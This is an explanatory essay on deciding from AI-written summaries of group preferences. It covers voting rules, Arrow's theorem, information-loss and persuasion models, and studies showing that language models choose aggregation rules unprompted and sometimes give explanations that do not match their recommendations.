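# Deciding from AI-written summaries of what a group wants

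## What it means to decide from a summary of preferences

Preference aggregation turns what many individuals want into one choice for all of them. An election does this with ballots and a counting rule. The process is usually looser when a ministry asks the public for written comments or a group of friends chooses a restaurant. Someone reads what people wrote, forms an impression and picks. Increasingly, a large language model (a program that produces text in reply to instructions) does the reading. It turns the preference data, which are individuals' votes, rankings, ratings or written opinions, into a paragraph or a list of points. A planner, meaning whoever decides for the group (an official, a committee, a company or sometimes the model itself), then acts on the summary and may never open the data.

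The Canadian and Scottish governments have used language models to sort and summarize answers to public consultations. On deliberation platforms, participants write statements and vote on one another's. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) describes one such platform, Remesh, which the United Nations uses in peacebuilding. Remesh gives the statements with broad support to a language model to condense. In group recommendation, people with conflicting tastes tell a chatbot their preferences and ask it for one film or restaurant.

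There are three questions to ask about any such summary: is it true, does it cover the people it describes, and does it lead to the decision that the full data would support? The third is the hardest to pose properly, because that decision is undefined until somebody names an aggregation rule, a stated procedure that turns individual preferences into one group choice. Revel and Pénigaud make the same point about democracies, arguing that there are many reasonable representations of what a people wants and that none exists independently of a procedure. Here, "collective outcome" means the choice that a stated rule yields when applied to the full preference data.

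Three rules matter most in what follows. Under *most first choices*, the option that the most people rank first wins. Under *pairwise majority*, the winner is the option that beats every other option in a two-way vote. Social choice theorists call this option the Condorcet winner, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who showed in 1785 that one may not exist. Under *total rating*, people score every option on a common scale, and the option with the highest sum wins. The first rule requires only each person's top choice, the second requires full rankings, and the third also requires strength of preference. A summary can therefore keep all the information one rule requires but lose information that another requires.

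### One hundred people and three true sentences

Suppose that 100 people must choose among A, B and C, and that they fall into three groups, with identical views inside each group.

| People | Ranking | Rating of A | Rating of B | Rating of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A, B, C | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 35 | C, B, A | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| 25 | B, C, A | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Total rating | | 400 | 740 | 475 |

A model might write any of these sentences about them:

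- A has the most first choices, with 40.
- A majority of 60 to 40 prefers C to A.
- Majorities prefer B to both alternatives, by 60 to 40 over A and by 65 to 35 over C.

All of the summaries are true. A planner who reads only about first choices picks A, one who reads only about the contest between C and A picks C, and one who learns how B fares against each rival picks B.

The sentence about C reports only one of the three contests, but that contest is the final round of an instant runoff. In this system, the option with the fewest first choices drops out and its supporters' votes pass to their next choice. B drops out with 25 votes, all 25 go to C, and C beats A by 60 to 40. Each of the three options therefore wins under a respectable voting rule.

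The ratings allow a measure of what a bad choice costs. *Decision loss* is how much worse the option chosen from the summary is than the option the full data would support, on a stated measure. If the measure is total rating, and W(x) stands for the total of option x, then

decision loss = (highest W among all options) − W(option chosen).

B's total is 40 × 7 + 35 × 6 + 25 × 10 = 740, and A's is 40 × 10 = 400. The planner who read only about first choices and picked A therefore fell 340 points short of B's total, or 3.4 points per person on a ten-point scale. Picking C would have fallen 265 points short.

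Whether picking A loses anything depends on the stated measure. If the measure is first choices, A is the best option, and picking B instead would lose 15 first choices. The ratings can matter as much as the rule. If all 100 rankings stayed the same but everyone gave their second choice 1 point, the totals would be A 400, C 375 and B 325, and A would win on total rating too. Adding ratings also assumes that one person's 7 means the same as another person's 7. The economist Kenneth Arrow thought that such sums "make no sense".

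For the same 100 people, a true summary that covers everyone can lead to a worse decision than a false one. "Forty people want A, 35 want C and 25 want B" is true and counts everybody, but a planner who relies on it chooses A, with a loss of 340. "Everybody's favourite is B" is false for 75 people, yet it leads the planner to choose B, with no loss.

This pattern also occurs in real elections. In *Comparative Analysis of Counting Methods Using Documented Ranked Preference Elections*, Calia, Conigliari and colleagues (2023) recount the ballots from the 2009 election for mayor of Burlington, Vermont. Kurt Wright had the most first choices (2,953), but Bob Kiss won the instant runoff and was re-elected. Andy Montroll had the fewest first choices of the three, but majorities preferred him to both Kiss (4,067 to 3,477) and Wright (4,597 to 3,668). Burlington's voters repealed instant runoff the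 following year.

### Arrow, Riker and "the will of the people"

Arrow's impossibility theorem, from 1951, rules out most hope of finding a counting method that would settle such cases for good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains that no procedure based on individual rankings of three or more options can meet all of these modest conditions: accept every possible combination of rankings, always return a consistent group ranking, respect unanimous preferences, give no one person the power to dictate, and compare any two options only by how people rank those two.

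Pairwise majority voting can produce inconsistent group preferences. If one person ranks A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Whichever option the group picks, two of the three people would prefer another. Arrow's theorem applies to rankings, so scores or grades can avoid it, but anyone who adds them up has to answer Arrow's doubt about comparing one person's numbers with another's.

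In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), the political scientist William Riker concluded from this that if the outcome depends on the method as well as on the voters, voting does not discover a popular will, and a government has nothing to obey. *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control* (Ingham, 2013) quotes his claim that populism fails not because it is morally wrong but "merely because it is empty". On this view, a planner who reads a summary to learn what the public wants is often looking for something that does not exist.

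Riker's critics, especially Gerry Mackie, reply that the troublesome combinations of preferences hardly ever occur. There is now good evidence that majority cycles are rare. In *On the prevalence of Condorcet’s paradox*, Barbaro and Kurella (2025) used post-election surveys from 253 national elections in 59 countries, converting people's like-or-dislike scores for parties and candidates into rankings. They found one cycle, in Peru's 2011 presidential election, and it disappeared when they weighted the sample to correct for under-represented voters.

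But the absence of cycles would not have helped the planner above. The 100 people's preferences contain no cycle, since B beats both rivals and C beats A. The planner needs different rules to agree, which is a stronger claim with weaker support. Calia and colleagues ran five counting methods on the ballots of 521 single-winner elections, and all five named the same winner in 85.4% of them. When one candidate beat every other head to head, that candidate also led on first choices 91.3% of the time. These figures probably overstate how often the rules agree. In the 430 elections where the researchers checked, 41.8% of voters had listed only one candidate, and the methods cannot disagree if every ballot holds a single name. Some of the races were also barely contested. Disagreement became more common as elections came closer to a tie, which is when the choice of rule matters most. Boehmer and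 Schaar (2022), in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, also report that voting rules often return the same winner, but their "voters" are mostly race results, music charts and statistical indicators, not people with opinions.

Small groups are less likely than large ones to have a pairwise winner. Electowiki's *Condorcet winner criterion* gives figures from Andrew Myers, who runs an online voting service. Of the service's non-political polls, 83% of those with at least 10 votes had a pairwise winner, compared with 98.8% of those with at least 300.

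Whether a pairwise winner exists also depends on what people are choosing between. Voters in an election pick from a short list, and Barbaro and Kurella suggest that one or a few lines of political conflict shape their preferences. If the options lie along a single line, such as a tax rate, and everyone prefers rates nearer to their own ideal, the middle person's ideal beats every other rate. Ingham contrasts this with a budget that a group must split among three categories. Even if everyone has an ideal split and leans towards compromise, a pairwise winner almost never exists, and where one does, an arbitrarily small change in preferences can remove it. A consultation on a national strategy, with open questions and dozens of possible measures, looks more like the budget than the tax rate, so the reassuring numbers from elections may not apply to it.

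In a later paper, *Why Arrow's Theorem Matters for Political Theory*, Ingham (2018) argues that the popular will would be a faulty test of legitimacy even if preference cycles were rare. He imagines a scrupulously fair election among decent candidates in which the voters' preferences form a cycle, so that for every candidate, a majority prefers someone else. If an outcome is legitimate only when the people consider no other outcome better, and "the people prefer" means that a majority does, then no candidate could legitimately win, although nobody has done anything wrong. Most of us would reject the principle rather than the election result. The principle is meant to hold for possible elections as well as actual ones, so it fails even if such an election is unlikely.

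Riker's argument does not rule out the more modest claim that an option wins under a particular rule. "Under pairwise majority, B wins" is true of the 100 people, and anyone with the data can check it. Revel and Pénigaud accept AI-written syntheses as a guide for public discussion but warn against letting them bind a decision or using them to justify one afterward. Their caution seems right for open-ended questions, but it is less compelling when the planner can see that several defensible rules agree on the full data, as pairwise majority and total rating do on B.

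### Four faults

A summary can bring a planner to A in four different ways, and the remedy differs for each.

The crudest is a **false statement**, such as "Most people chose A" when 40 out of 100 did. Anyone with the data can refute it by counting.

An **omission** is harder to define. "A has the most first choices" is true, but the planner wouldn't learn from it that the other 60 people all rank A last. Yet every useful summary is lossy, meaning that the preference data can't be reconstructed from it. Missing detail is a fault only if it would have changed the decision (formal results address how much it can change), and this again depends on the rule. The 60 last places are irrelevant to a planner who is committed to first choices, but nearly anyone else would consider them the most important fact about A.

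A summary can also favour one option through **selection**, the choice of which facts to include. For example, it might truthfully report that A has the most first choices, that all of A's supporters give it 10 out of 10, and that B has the fewest first choices. All three facts favour A, though this may be unintentional, since a habit of opening with the largest group and describing its views most fully would have the same effect. Plain omission, such as cutting for length, should remove points in favour of all the options, whereas selection mainly removes those in favour of A's rivals. A single summary is rarely enough to tell which has happened. It would help to swap the labels on the options, or to collect summaries of many different groups, and see whether the tilt persists.

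The fourth fault is an **unstated choice of rule**, as in "The group's choice is A." This sentence is neither true nor false until someone supplies a rule for combining preferences, yet it reads like a finding. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, measured how readily language models write such sentences. Each case gave a model two people's ratings of five options, chosen so that one option had the highest total but another was best under a rule protecting the less satisfied person. When not told how to combine the ratings, GPT-5.6 Sol recommended a single option in 93.3% of cases, Qwen 3.6 Plus in 96.1% and Claude Sonnet 5 in 97.9%.

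The models did not agree on which rule to use. On artificial ratings, GPT recommended the option with the highest total 95.5% of the time, Qwen 59.2% and Claude 43.9%. All three applied either rule without error when told which to use, so lack of skill does not explain the difference. Individual models also lacked a settled rule. When Du repeated an identical prompt, the recommendation changed in 8% to 20% of cases, depending on the model. Working from two people's numerical ratings is very different from working from thousands of written responses, but the longer task leaves at least as much room for an unstated rule.

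A rule for combining preferences can also enter during training, before anyone asks for a summary. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of fitting a model to human preferences, people compare pairs of answers and the model learns to produce the kind they favour. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) builds on an earlier proof that this amounts to a Borda count, which gives each option points according to its place in each person's ranking. In the paper's example, three people rank blue first, then red, then green, and two rank red first, then green, then blue. Red wins by 7 points to 6, although a majority ranks blue first. The result concerns how training combines the preferences of the people who compare answers, and does not show that a trained model uses a Borda count when it summarizes somebody else's data.

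An unstated rule is easy to fix, at least in small cases. When the users in Du's study told the model not to decide how to trade off their preferences, and to consult them if reasonable approaches led to different choices, Claude and Qwen never recommended a single option in the cases where the two rules led to different options, and GPT did so once in 1,200. In almost every reply, the models explained which option each approach led to and asked the users which approach they wanted.

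## How lost or selected information changes a decision

Once a planner has specified an aggregation rule, we can ask what the planner loses by applying it to a summary instead of the data. Statisticians, economists and computer scientists answered versions of this question long before language models existed, in studying experiments, vote counting and courtroom persuasion. Their theorems assume tidier summaries than a model writes, but they show which kinds of missing detail can make a decision much worse.

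### More data never hurts a planner who can use it

Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, asked when one source of information is at least as good as another for every decision-maker, whatever that person wants and believes. The answer depends on *garbling*. A summary is a garbling of the preference data if someone could produce it from the data alone, by dropping detail, adding random errors, or both. In symbols, let s be what people actually want, σ(d | s) the probability that these wishes produce the data d, and κ(d, t) the probability that a summarizer who receives d writes the text t. Then

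probability of reading t, given s = Σ κ(d, t) × σ(d | s), summed over every possible d.

The wishes s do not appear in κ, because the summarizer learns about people only through the data. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) states that garbling can lower a decision-maker's expected utility or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. A planner who holds the data could always run the summarizer on it and act on the output, so holding the data cannot make the planner worse off.

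This covers a model's random fabrications and omissions, but not its use of outside knowledge, such as how the same town answered last year, which may give the summary information that the data lack.

Blackwell's theorem is about the average over all the data sets a planner might face, and it assumes the planner knows how the summarizer behaves. It is therefore consistent with the example in which the false sentence "Everybody's favourite is B" led to a better decision than a true one. That sentence happened to suit those 100 people, but a summarizer that wrote it about every group would give the planner no information.

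*Information and Learning in Economic Theory (2022)* proves the converse, that if one summary is not a garbling of another, some planner with some goal does better with the first. For most pairs of summaries, therefore, neither is better for every planner. For example, first choices are better for some planners and pairwise margins for others, because neither can be worked out from the other. Two people with exactly opposite rankings cancel out in every pairwise contest, whichever options they put first, so the margins don't reveal their first choices.

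Blackwell assumes that reading takes no time or effort, but a planner with 5,000 responses and one free afternoon can't use the full data. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, makes the same idealization explicit, stating that without extra assumptions a signal's form is "theoretically irrelevant to its ability to convey information". Limited reading time is one such extra assumption. For a planner with that limit, the fair comparison is between the summary and whatever they would otherwise read.

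A random sample is a tougher competitor than it looks. Suppose the planner ignores the summary and reads the ratings of ten of the 100 people, drawn at random. B has the highest total in about 93% of such draws. If the planner tosses a coin when there is a tie, the average decision loss is about 16 points, compared with 340 for the planner who read a true sentence about everybody's first choices and picked A. (A summary that gave the three rating totals would beat both.)

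Small random samples often miss rare views. If 2% of 5,000 respondents raise a point, someone who reads 50 responses at random has a 36% chance of missing it. A model can process all 5,000, so AI summaries are most useful for finding rare views, provided the model includes them in the summary.

### What a summary must keep

*Compiling the votes of a subelectorate* (Chevaleyre, Lang and colleagues, 2009) examines how small a record of votes can be if it must still yield the right winner after more votes arrive. Its examples of late votes include ballots from citizens abroad and a colleague's late reply about a meeting date. Two sets of votes are equivalent under a rule if adding the same extra votes to both always produces the same winner. A record must distinguish sets that are not equivalent, but it can ignore all other differences. The *compilation complexity* of a rule is the number of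 bits in the smallest such record.

*Voting Compilation Revisited* (Chevaleyre, Lang and Maudet, 2026) lists what the record must contain for several common voting rules. The right-hand column below gives the number of entries for ten options, though some of the instant-runoff entries can be derived from others.

| Rule | What the record must keep | For the 100 people | Entries for ten options |
|---|---|---|---|
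| Most first choices | One tally per option | A 40, B 25, C 35 | 10 |
| Pairwise majority | The margin in every two-way contest | A against B −20, B against C +30, A against C −20 | 45 |
| Instant runoff | For each option and each set of rivals, how many people rank the option above the whole set | The tallies and margins above | 5,110 |

Pairwise majority needs the margin of each contest as well as the winner, because later responses can reverse a contest. Suppose 25 more people respond, all ranking A, B, C. A now beats both B and C by 65 to 60, so A becomes the pairwise winner. A planner who had kept only "majorities prefer B to both alternatives" could not have known whether 25 late responses were enough to change the result.

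The same problem arises without latecomers if a program splits a long consultation into batches, summarizes each one and then summarizes the summaries. For example, the 100 people could be divided into three batches in which the counts for A and B are 20 and 14, 20 and 13, and 0 and 33. Two of the three batch summaries would correctly report that a majority prefers A, so a combined summary could easily state that most people do. Adding the margins of +6, +7 and −33 gives the correct overall margin of −20.

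According to the 2026 paper, however, if no more votes can arrive, the smallest sufficient record for almost any rule is just the name of the winner. For example, after a consultation has closed, a planner committed to pairwise majority loses nothing by reading only "B wins under pairwise majority".

But such a planner could not check the claim, or choose a replacement if B turned out to be illegal. Someone with the three margins could see at once that C beats A, while someone with only the winner's name would have to go back to the data. Checking was also part of the original motivation. Chevaleyre and colleagues describe districts that count their own ballots in front of party delegates and publish the tallies, so that any voter can add them up and confirm the national result. This works only if the rule requires a record short enough to publish, such as ten tallies rather than 5,110.

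### The cost of not knowing how much people care

None of the records in the table includes strength of preference. A planner who wants the highest total rating but has only rankings or first choices must guess at it, and Procaccia and Rosenschein (2006), in *The distortion of cardinal preferences in voting*, introduced a measure of how badly the guess can go. With W(x) again standing for the total rating of option x,

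distortion = the largest possible value of W(best option) / W(chosen option),

where "possible" covers every set of ratings that fits what the planner knows. A distortion of 1 means that the planner is certain to choose the best option.

For the 100 people, the realized ratio is 740/400 = 1.85 if the planner picks A and 740/475 = 1.56 if the planner picks C. Calculating these ratios requires the ratings, while distortion provides a guarantee to someone who doesn't have them.

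The guarantee requires a common scale, since otherwise one person's very large rating could outweigh everyone else's. Usually, each person's ratings are scaled to sum to 1. On that scale, A's realized ratio rises slightly, to 1.97. The table shows the worst possible ratio for each choice as the planner learns more about the 100 people.

| What the planner knows | Picks A | Picks B | Picks C |
|---|---|---|---|
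| First choices only | 4.56 | 7.90 | 5.50 |
| Full rankings | 4.56 | 5.80 | 4.86 |
| Ratings | 1.97 | 1.00 | 1.53 |

The figure of 4.56 comes from a hypothetical case in which A's 40 supporters barely prefer it and each give every option a third of a point. C's 35 supporters each give C a whole point, and B's 25 supporters each split theirs equally between B and C. C then totals 60.8 points and A totals 13.3, a ratio of 4.56 before rounding the totals.

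A is the cautious choice in both of the first two rows, even though B is best. Full rankings don't help enough because B depends on second choices, and the same rankings could come from a group in which hardly anyone cares about a second choice. A planner who saw only first choices, and picked A to limit the worst case, reasoned correctly from a summary that left out the facts needed to see that B was best. Distortion is also a very pessimistic measure because it doesn't account for how likely the worst case is. A planner with reason to think that most people would find B acceptable would be right to disregard it.

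Mandal, Procaccia and colleagues, in *Efficient and Thrifty Voting by Any Means Necessary* (2019), studied how quickly the guarantee improves as each voter supplies more bits of information. With m options, naming a favourite takes log₂ m bits, and the lowest distortion a rule without randomness can achieve grows in proportion to m². A full ranking takes many more bits (about 525 instead of 6.6 for 100 options), yet the distortion still grows at the same rate.

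Asking people for their favourite option and one well-chosen extra bit can reduce distortion more than asking for a full ranking. If there are m options and people also say whether their favourite accounts for more than 1/√m of their total value (a tenth for 100 options), distortion grows no faster than m√m. For 100 options, that is 1,000 instead of 10,000 with a ranking, ignoring constant factors. If people instead place every option in one of roughly log m ranges of value, distortion stays below a fixed number however many options there are, and for large m this takes fewer bits than a ranking. But if every voter answers the same fixed question, keeping distortion down to d takes at least on the order of m/d² bits from each voter.

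These results concern the number of bits each voter supplies, but a summary compresses everyone's answers together, so the bounds do not transfer directly. They are most relevant when a model sorts individual responses. Suppose someone writes that they prefer B but could live with C, and that A would force them to close their shop. If the model files this under "supports B", later counting cannot recover how strongly the person objects to A.

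### When the author wants a particular answer

In the cases so far, no one had a motive for leaving information out. If the writer of a summary favours one option, a sceptical reader can sometimes correct completely for the writer's selection of information. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom both studied sellers who know more about their goods than buyers do. Milgrom's salesman can report or conceal any data about a product but cannot misreport it.

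Suppose quality runs from 1 to 10. A salesman whose product is a 10 will disclose it. Buyers can then infer that silence means 9 or less, so a salesman with a 9 will disclose that too, because otherwise buyers would group his product with worse ones. The same reasoning applies to each lower rating. If buyers assume the worst about whatever a salesman withholds, he does best to disclose everything.

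The same reasoning works on "A has the most first choices, with 40", if the reader knows that the author wants A to win. In the worst case for A that fits this sentence, the other 60 people all rank A last, and A loses both of its contests by 60 to 40. That is true of these 100 people, so a sceptic who assumes the worst recovers A's full record, which the author hoped to hide.

Milgrom's full-disclosure result depends on costless communication and on the reader being able to detect that something is missing. A 300-word summary of 5,000 responses meets neither condition. It has to leave out nearly everything, so a point's absence could mean that the summary's author hid it, that there was no room for it, or that nobody raised it. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* analyses a seller whose quality test is sometimes inconclusive and who discloses the result only when the product is good.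 Buyers can't tell whether the seller's silence means a bad product or an inconclusive test, so they judge a bad product to be slightly better than it is.

Scepticism also helps a reader choose only if they suspect a bias in a particular direction. A reader who suspects a bias towards A can mark A down, but one who has no idea which option the author favours can only mark everything down, which leaves the ranking unchanged. It would help to decide beforehand what the summary must include, such as every tally and every pairwise margin. Omissions would then be easy to notice, and the reader would have some justification for assuming the worst about them.

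### Persuading a planner who knows the rule

In *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), the interested party, called the sender, instead decides in advance how the report will depend on the facts and must then stick to that rule. The original example is a prosecutor who chooses which tests to run and has to disclose the results. The numbers in that example apply equally well to a consultation.

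Suppose a planner thinks there is a 0.3 probability that a majority supports a policy, and will adopt the policy if that probability reaches 0.5. The sender wants the policy adopted regardless and commits to the following rule:

- If a majority supports the policy, the report is always favourable.
- If no majority supports it, the report is favourable with probability 3/7 and unfavourable with probability 4/7.

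In 100 such consultations, 30 have majority support and produce favourable reports. So do 3/7 of the other 70, which makes another 30. After a favourable report, the probability of majority support is therefore

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.5,

and the planner acts. The sender gets the policy adopted 60% of the time, although a majority supports it only 30% of the time and the planner knows exactly what the sender is doing.

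The sender's reports don't make the planner right more often. Without any report, the planner would never act and would be right 70% of the time. With the full data, the planner would always be right. With the sender's reports, the planner acts correctly in 30 of 100 cases, acts wrongly in 30 and correctly declines in 40, so the planner is still right 70% of the time.

The sender can't push the figure above 60%, because more undeserved favourable reports would lower the planner's belief below 0.5. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender who cannot make commitments does no better. But this limit applies only if the planner adjusts for the rule. A planner who takes every favourable report at face value will act as often as the sender likes.

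The sender also depends on knowing the planner's starting probability and on being believed. If that probability were 0.25 instead of 0.3, the same rule would raise it only to 0.44, and the planner would never act. *Data-Driven Persuasion (2025)* considers a sender who doesn't know this number, such as a prosecutor who knows only that the court convicts 40% of defendants. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* finds that messages persuade less when the sender's commitment to the rule is not fully credible.

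A fixed language model with a fixed prompt resembles a commitment, since both exist before the responses come in. The commitment is loose because Du's models sometimes changed their recommendation when the prompt stayed the same, and a company may update its model midway through a consultation. Planners also rarely know how often a given model writes a favourable summary that the data do not support. A government could tighten the commitment by publishing the prompt and model version before a consultation opens, much as medical researchers register trials before enrolling patients. Publishing them is worthwhile, but who writes the prompt matters at least as much, since the planner in the example knows the rule exactly and still gains nothing from the reports.

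The assumption that fits worst is that the model has a goal, because its selection may be only a habit, such as opening with the largest group. The planner can do the calculation without assuming a goal, and needs to know only how often the model writes a favourable summary when a majority doesn't support the policy, which we can call h. If the model always writes a favourable summary when a majority does support the policy, a favourable summary justifies acting as long as h is no more than 3/7, or about 43%. There is no reason to expect a habit to put h at that limit, where the summaries become worthless to the planner. With h at 20%, the planner would be 68% confident after a favourable summary and would decide correctly 86% of the time.

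Habits need a different remedy. Milgrom's salesman discloses more when buyers are sceptical, but a model that habitually opens with the largest group will do so however sceptical its readers are. The planner has to estimate h instead, by running the model on consultations for which the full counts are already known.

This kind of estimate is reliable only if nobody who wants a particular result chooses among the model's outputs. Suppose an official who wants the policy asks the same model for five summaries and forwards the most favourable one. If h is 20% and the summaries vary independently, at least one of the five will be favourable in 67% of the consultations without majority support. A planner who knew that the official had picked the favourable summary from five would be only 39% confident of majority support and would decline the policy, while one who didn't know would be 68% confident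 and would adopt it.

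## A model that chooses for a group and explains the choice

Suppose two people ask a chatbot where to have dinner. One rates restaurant X 10 out of 10 and restaurant Y 6, while the other rates X 3 and Y 6. The chatbot recommends a restaurant and explains why in one sentence. That sentence is a short summary of the group's preferences, and because there are only four ratings, anyone can check whether it fits the recommendation.

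Researchers who study group recommendation have names for the rules a model might follow here. Let r₁(a) and r₂(a) be two people's ratings of option a. Under the *additive rule*, the model chooses the option with the highest total rating, r₁(a) + r₂(a). Under *least misery*, it protects the less satisfied person by choosing the option with the highest minimum rating, min(r₁(a), r₂(a)). Under *most pleasure*, it considers only the highest rating that anyone gives each option, and under *approval*, it counts the ratings above some threshold.

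| Rule | X | Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 10 + 3 = 13 | 6 + 6 = 12 | X |
| Least misery | 3 | 6 | Y |
| Most pleasure | 10 | 6 | X |
| Approval, counting ratings above 5 | 1 | 2 | Y |
| Approval, counting ratings above 7 | 1 | 0 | X |

"X has the higher total" and "Y is better for whoever is less happy" are both true, and each supports the restaurant it names. "Y has the higher average" is false, because the averages are 6.5 for X and 6 for Y. "Y is more popular" can't be checked until someone defines popularity, since each restaurant is one person's favourite.

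An accurate explanation lets the diners object to the rule as well as the restaurant. The second diner might reject the additive rule because it chose a restaurant they rated 3. If the explanation is inaccurate, the diners will argue about a rule that did not produce the recommendation.

### Explanations that don't fit the recommendations

Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025), in *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?*, tested four small open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Mistral NeMo, Gemma 3 and Phi-4. The researchers invented 1,500 groups of four people and gave each person random ratings from 0 to 100 for 25, 50 or 75 items. They asked each model for a ranked top ten for each group and an explanation that a layperson could follow, but didn't specify a rule for combining the ratings.

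They then compared each list with the top ten that each rule would produce. Their measure, NDCG, reaches 1 for a perfect match and gives more weight to the top places. These are the averages for groups with 25 items.

| Model | Additive | Most pleasure | Least misery | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Mistral | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Gemma | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
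| Phi | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Random list | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Llama and Mistral came closest to the additive rule at every size, and so did Phi with 50 or 75 items. Gemma came closest to the most pleasure rule with 25 and 50 items, and equally close to both rules with 75. The gaps between columns are small partly because an item with one very high rating usually has a fairly high total too, so a list that follows one rule will also score well on the other.

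The researchers classified the explanations by searching them for keywords, and one explanation could fall into several categories. The table gives the percentage of explanations in each category, first for 25 items and then for 75.

| Model | Averaging | Similarity | Diversity | Undefined popularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 21, then 74 | 26, then 75 | 15, then 6 | 76, then 23 |
| Mistral | 67, then 78 | 1, then 1 | 11, then 64 | 25, then 22 |
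| Gemma | 74, then 79 | 5, then 1 | 27, then 26 | 24, then 18 |
| Phi | 97, then 94 | 0, then 1 | 28, then 46 | 2, then 6 |

Gemma's explanations are the most misleading. With 25 items, about three quarters of them cited averaging, but the lists looked more like the result of "most pleasure", a rule that ranks each item by its highest individual rating. Suppose four people rate one item 98, 10, 10 and 10, and all rate another item 70. Most pleasure puts the first item on top, although its average is 32 and the second item's is 70. A group that had read that its ratings were averaged would expect the second item to come first.

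Llama's explanations matched its lists less well as the number of items grew. Its lists scored 76% of the way from a random list to a perfect additive one with 25 items, but only 61% with 75 items. Over the same range, the share of explanations citing averaging more than tripled.

"Undefined popularity" covers phrases such as "the most popular items", with no threshold or count. These phrases leave the choice of rule unstated, which matters because the rule can change the result. In the approval rows for the two diners, moving the threshold from 5 to 7 changes the winner. The claims about diversity are odder, because the items had only labels and ratings, so there was no genre or cuisine to diversify. At most, a model could have picked items that different people liked.

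The paper's abstract describes averaging as "resembling but not identical to" adding, but everyone in these groups rated every item, so averaging just divides each total by four and leaves the order unchanged. An explanation that cites averaging is therefore accurate for an additive list, and some of the apparent mismatch is not a fault. The two methods could rank items differently if people skipped some. An item with a single rating of 10 would beat an item with four ratings of 7 on average (10 to 7) but lose on total (10 to 28). In a consultation where few people comment on each proposal, this difference could decide the outcome.

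The evidence is also indirect, because Waterschoot and colleagues compared average similarity scores with the overall frequency of keywords and did not test whether each explanation fitted its own list. Keyword searches can also misclassify explanations. For example, a remark that a group has diverse tastes could count as a claim to have sought diversity. When the researchers labelled 100 explanations by hand, agreement with the keyword method was 0.76 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

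The results also don't show whether a model misdescribed its method or described it correctly but carried it out badly. A model that says "I averaged the ratings" might have tried to do that and made arithmetic errors. The prompt told the models to return only the list and the explanation, so they had no room to write out sums on 100 to 300 ratings.

### Following a stated rule as the group grows

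Bad arithmetic is a plausible explanation. In *The Pitfalls of Growing Group Complexity* (Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile, 2025), the same researchers told small models which rule to apply and how it works. They used 1,000 random groups of two, four or eight people with 5 to 50 items, so a model had to handle 10 to 400 ratings. Both studies used Llama 3.1 and Phi-4, but this one used earlier versions of Mistral and Gemma.

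Phi-4 found a correct top item 83% of the time, Mistral 73%, and Llama and Gemma 56%. Phi-4 was almost perfect up to 80 ratings, but every model's accuracy declined from 100 ratings onward. Across the four models, accuracy was 82% for the most pleasure rule, 69% for approval, 62% for additive and 58% for least misery. A model that can't reliably add ratings when told to will also produce lists that don't match its explanation when it says it averaged them.

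The scoring was generous. Several items often tied for first place, and an answer counted as correct if it included any of them. This helped Mistral, which named an average of 3.8 items, while the correct answers contained an average of 2.9.

Asking for an explanation barely helped. For groups with 50 items, it raised Phi-4's accuracy from 57% to 59%, which suggests that the model did not use the explanation to work out its choice. Replacing the anonymous items with film titles lowered accuracy slightly, to 53%. Showing the model three solved examples of the same rule raised accuracy to 85%.

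The layout of the data mattered about as much. With 400 ratings, Phi-4 was right 40% of the time when the prompt listed them item by item, but only 16% when it listed them person by person. Preference data normally arrive person by person, as ballots or completed forms, so anyone who pastes them straight into a prompt may be using the worse layout.

### Who chooses the rule

Newer models do not make these mistakes on small tables. When told which rule to use, the three that Du tested (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus) made no errors in 1,500 trials. Researchers can therefore study which rule a model chooses separately from whether it can follow one.

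Du's full experiment used 2,000 cases, each with two people and five options. Half the cases used random ratings from 0 to 10, and half used real ratings from MovieLens, a film recommendation site. The additive rule and least misery chose different options in 1,200 cases, called conflict cases, and the other 800 were controls. Each model answered every case under three prompts, giving 18,000 responses in total.

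The prompts differed in who had authority over the rule for combining the ratings. In the conflict cases, the models nearly always recommended a single option when the prompt left this unspecified, and nearly always asked when the users kept the decision for themselves. The third prompt instructed the model to pick a reasonable rule, make a recommendation and briefly explain its approach. With that prompt, all three models recommended a single option every time.

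But which option the users got depended on the model. In one case, the first user gave option C a 1 and option D a 4, while the second gave C a 9 and D a 4. C has the higher total (10 against 8), but D has the higher minimum (4 against 1). When the decision was delegated to the models, GPT and Qwen recommended C, citing the combined ratings, and Claude recommended D, citing the minimum. Each explanation fit its recommendation, so the users could see which rule had decided the outcome, but not why the model had used that rule.

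This table shows how often each model recommended the additive winner in conflict cases. Nearly all the other recommendations were for the least-misery winner.

| Model | Random ratings, rule not mentioned | Random ratings, delegated | Film ratings, rule not mentioned | Film ratings, delegated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 79.2% | 55.6% | 58.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.9% | 52.8% | 26.9% | 40.5% |
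| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 59.2% | 81.0% | 60.9% | 86.0% |

GPT seems to strongly favour adding on the random ratings, but it is close to an even split on the film ratings. This may be because real ratings cluster, so that protecting the less satisfied person reduces the total less, though this is only a guess. Predictions of GPT's behaviour on real ratings would have been badly wrong if they were based on a test with artificial ones.

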